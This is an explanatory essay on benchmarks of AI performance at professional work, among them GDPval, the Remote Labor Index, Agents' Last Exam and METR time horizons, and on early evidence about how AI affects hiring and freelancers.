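The experts' forecast looks about right. Some of the survey's harder numeracy questions involve calculations such as how long an electric car takes to pay for itself, while GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. Models are more likely to make mistakes on the charts and web pages that many of the survey's questions use, since misread images caused most of their errors in Google DeepMind's test of easy questions. A current model might miss an occasional question, but it would probably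 still outscore nearly everyone, because fewer than 2% of adults reach the top level in either subject.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because a skill that a job requires can be only part of the job. A letting agent may never read anything harder than a tenancy agreement, but she also shows people round flats, judges which applicants will pay the rent, and remembers which landlords dislike phone calls. A machine that reads better than she does has shown only one of the abilities she needs. Researchers have to test AI on the work itself to find out whether it has the others.

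### Tests built from paid work

*GDPval* (2025) describes one of the best-known tests of AI on professional work, which OpenAI built. The test covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, and people in those occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average and sometimes several weeks. Other professionals compare a model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which.

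In *GDPVAL*, Arora (2025) discusses the 70.9% "win rate" that GPT-5.2 achieved against professionals in December 2025. This figure counts ties as well as wins, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If graders called a fifth of the comparisons ties, for example, it would win 40%, tie 20% and score 60%. GPT-5.2 probably did outperform the professionals, but by less than the 70.9% figure suggests.

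Later models have often been rated on a variant called GDPval-AA. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 complete review* lists a rating of 1932 for Claude Fable 5, 42 points ahead of the next model in the comparison. The rating doesn't measure how often Fable 5 would beat a professional.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 of them in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. They are worth more than $140,000 in total, or about $600 each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Each agent gets the client's brief and files, and people compare its work with that of the professional who did the job. A project counts as automated only if a paying client would accept the AI's version.

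| Date | Leading system | Projects automated |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the first three scores. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the last, along with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026) reported an initial July score of 16.1%, which was provisional because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects.

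The July failures often looked close to professional work at first glance. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no textures.

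Cost matters too. The evaluators let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If it had spent the full amount every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950 ($150 divided by its 15.8% success rate), more than the $600 the average project was worth. At Fable 5.2's success rate and the same budget, each accepted project would cost about $360. A client would also have to pay someone to check which projects had succeeded.

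*Agents' Last Exam*, by Clauday's team at Berkeley, concentrates on work in specialist software, such as building 3D models in Siemens NX and analysing brain scans in FSLeyes. The team built its 1,490 tasks, which cover 55 fields, with more than 250 industry experts. On the hardest of the three tiers, the average pass rate across all the systems tested was 2.6%.

In July 2026, The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* reported that models had scored below 25% in a Berkeley study of more than 50 industries. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Both figures almost certainly refer to the same test, since the university, the number of fields and the scores match, but they may not measure the same thing.

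The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reports that GPT-5.5 fully passed 24.0% of the tasks and had a mean score of 42.8%, which includes credit for partly finished work. The AI software company Vellum reproduces OpenAI's later best result, 59.3%, with only the label "Score, %", so it could be either measure. If it is a pass rate, OpenAI's best result more than doubled in a few months, but if it is a mean score, the gain was a smaller, though still large, 16.5 points.

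Progress has also been fast in office work. *APEX-Agents* (2026) introduced a test based on the work of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, and the best agent in January scored 24.0%. By September, *APEX Benchmarks*, published by Mercor, the company behind the test, showed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, with a margin of error of about five points. Mercor had revised the test in between, so part of the increase could come from changes to the tasks.

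### Why one model scored both 71% and 2.5%

GPT-5.2 took three of these tests within a few months. It matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval, scored just under 24% on APEX-Agents, and automated 2.5% of the projects on the RLI. An estimate of how much professional work it could do would therefore depend heavily on which test was used.

The kind of work explains part of the gap. GDPval draws on well-paid desk jobs that produce a lot of documents, and language models are well suited to that work. Many RLI projects require an agent to operate design or video software and judge the result by eye. Agents' Last Exam shows a similar divide, with pass rates above 60% in computational mathematics and below 30% in visual media.

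GDPval tasks are also more self-contained. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, think this is true to some extent of all three tests GPT-5.2 took. They expect AIs with higher scores to be more useful, but don't think even very high scores would show that AI could do a whole profession's work from start to finish.

Completeness matters because one mistake can spoil a project. Suppose a job has ten steps and an AI system gets each one right 95% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it completes the whole job correctly about 60% of the time:

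0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

An AI system that gets each step of a ten-step job right 95% of the time would score 95% if it were graded step by step, but a client who needed every step to be right would reject about 40% of its jobs. A person with the same error rate would do no better unless she noticed and corrected some of her mistakes. If she corrected half of them, she would get 97.5% of steps right and complete about 78% of the jobs without an error.

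This may be part of the reason RLI scores have risen so quickly. If every RLI project had ten equally difficult steps, Fable 5's score of 15.8% would mean it got each step right about 83% of the time, and Fable 5.2's 41.3% would mean about 92%. Halving the error rate on each step would therefore multiply the success rate by about two and a half.

The Center for AI Safety found that AI did no worse on projects that take people longer. If failures came mainly from accumulated slips, it should have done worse, since longer projects presumably have more steps. Models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. A model that lacks an ability the project requires will fail even if the project has few steps.

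The same work can get different scores from different graders. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human evaluations of older models. The judge gave newer models scores that were far too high.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still put the models in roughly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking progress. But a judge has to open the 3D file and look around to catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom, and current agents are weak at using software this way. As models produce more convincing work, careless graders will probably overrate them by more.

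### METR's time horizon

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes to do a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

METR introduced the original measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It timed people with relevant professional experience on the tasks and ran each model on them several times. For each model, it then fitted a curve showing how the success rate fell as tasks took people longer, and found the task length at which the curve crossed 50%.

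METR averaged only the successful human attempts. Suppose ten engineers try a task, four finish in about two hours, and six give up after eight. The task counts as a two-hour task even though most of the engineers couldn't do it. This makes some hard tasks look short, which lowers the measured horizon of a model that can do them. It also means that models are compared with the people who succeeded, not with the median engineer or a typical adult.

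Progress has been very fast. The best models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025, when METR estimated that it was doubling every seven months, or growing a little more than threefold a year. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months:

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

At that pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

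The exact number of hours is much less certain than the trend. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, so the strongest models were running out of tasks they couldn't do. Understanding AI notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes an update called Time Horizon 1.1, in which METR had already added longer tasks and removed flawed ones.

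The model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, and most of the tasks involve software, so the horizon doesn't show that a company can hand over three days of any employee's work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to how often people share METR's chart as a sign that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The RLI results support the objection, because project length didn't predict whether models would succeed on that broader range of work.

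### From tasks to jobs

Employees rarely get briefs as complete as the ones in these tests. A manager might ask for "the usual report" and rely on the employee to know which figures the board will question, which client is about to leave, and that last year's spreadsheet contains a mistake. A benchmark designer has to include this kind of knowledge in the brief or choose a task that doesn't require it, because otherwise an outsider couldn't do the task.

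Epoch AI ran a test closer to ordinary employment, giving six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its general index of AI capability. Epoch AI is a small research group, so its tasks may not resemble those of a typical office, but an employer would want to compare models with employees in the same way.

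Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) is more favourable, and reports that the models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that wouldn't otherwise have been feasible. The two accounts are compatible, since a system can be extremely useful to an employee without being able to replace her.

Whether automation is worthwhile can also depend on the cost of mistakes. Suppose an accountant charges $500 to prepare a set of accounts and makes a serious mistake 1% of the time, while an AI system costs $5 and makes one 5% of the time.

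| Cost of a serious mistake | Average total cost with the accountant | Average total cost with the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $510 | $55 |
| $20,000 | $700 | $1,005 |

The same system is worth the money for some clients but not others. The accountant can also take responsibility for her work. Unlike the software, she has a reason to be careful, because if she is negligent, the client can sue her and her professional body can strike her off. A company could solve this by having her check and sign the AI's accounts, but it would still need an accountant.

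A firm with eight analysts, each working 40 hours a week, might need fewer of them even if AI can't do any one analyst's whole job. If AI takes over tasks that used to fill 30 of each analyst's hours, but each analyst has to spend 5 hours checking the results, the old workload falls to 15 hours per analyst, or 120 hours in total. Three people could handle that, so the other five could lose their jobs unless lower prices bring in more work.

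People who say that AI automates "tasks, not jobs" are therefore right about what the tests measure, but that distinction offers workers little protection. How many people a firm employs depends on the steps that still need a person and on the demand for its services.

### Work that is easy to check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked reliably, and on open-ended ones.

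The way models are trained gives a good reason to expect such a gap. Developers can let a model attempt a problem many times and reward correct answers, which is much easier when a computer can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that tasks that are harder to check may not have seen the same speedup. Research tasks can also be made easy to check, as Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately did in their test, where the best model beat experts at designing AI experiments.

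The gap can appear within a single field. Models now match or beat skilled people on many coding tasks that a computer can mark, but code that produces the right output can still be hard to maintain. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a change to a program is good enough to merge into a real open-source project, and the best score in November was 49.1% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

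But AI is also improving at open-ended work, such as animation and bathroom design, that nobody can mark with an answer key. The leading RLI score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. It finds that AI mostly improves continuously across a broad range of tasks, with little evidence of sudden jumps in a few.

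That is some of the best evidence that much professional work will be easy to automate. Its main limit is that it includes only tasks that a language model could attempt in text. Existing tests also leave out most work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* examined 29 AI benchmarks and found that they covered 924 of the 18,797 tasks in the US government's list of occupations, or about 5%. The benchmarks covered 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but only 12 of 89 kinds of healthcare practitioner. We know most about the jobs whose work is easiest to turn into a test, and those may also be the easiest to automate.

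### What has happened to employment

If professional work were already easy to automate, we would expect to see some effect on hiring. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) examined 34.8 million US job postings by public companies for such an effect. He estimated each company's exposure to AI agents from how closely its share price moved with the total weekly use of agents. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11% lower growth in postings over the next six months, and 3.20% lower over nine.

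The slowdown was concentrated in non-senior jobs, with no statistically significant effect for senior ones. We would expect this if agents could do the well-defined tasks that companies give to junior staff but not the work of deciding what those tasks should be. However, high interest rates or earlier over-hiring could also explain it, if they were already reducing junior hiring in the industries that investors expect agents to affect. The data also cover postings rather than jobs, and a company can advertise less without employing fewer people.

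Company announcements are also hard to interpret. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which US companies blamed AI for more than 100,000 job cuts in the first half of 2026. The count omits companies that cut jobs because of AI without saying so, but it may also include cuts with other causes, since executives may prefer to tell investors that they are adopting new technology than that sales are poor.

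Automation should affect freelancers sooner than employees, because clients can stop hiring freelancers without dismissing anyone. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 freelancers on the website Upwork between 2021 and early 2026. After ChatGPT came out, demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7%. Freelancers' education, job history and client ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while their hourly rate became a better predictor.

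Clients may have decided that a cheap freelancer with a chatbot is as good as an expensive one. They may also have stopped trusting polished profiles, now that a chatbot can write one for anyone. Only the first explanation implies that AI has made the expensive freelancer's skill less valuable.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork from November 2026, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies would like AI to be good for freelancers, and clients may simply use AI in projects that were already bigger. Even so, some illustrators may be losing small commissions while some programmers in the same market find work building AI tools.
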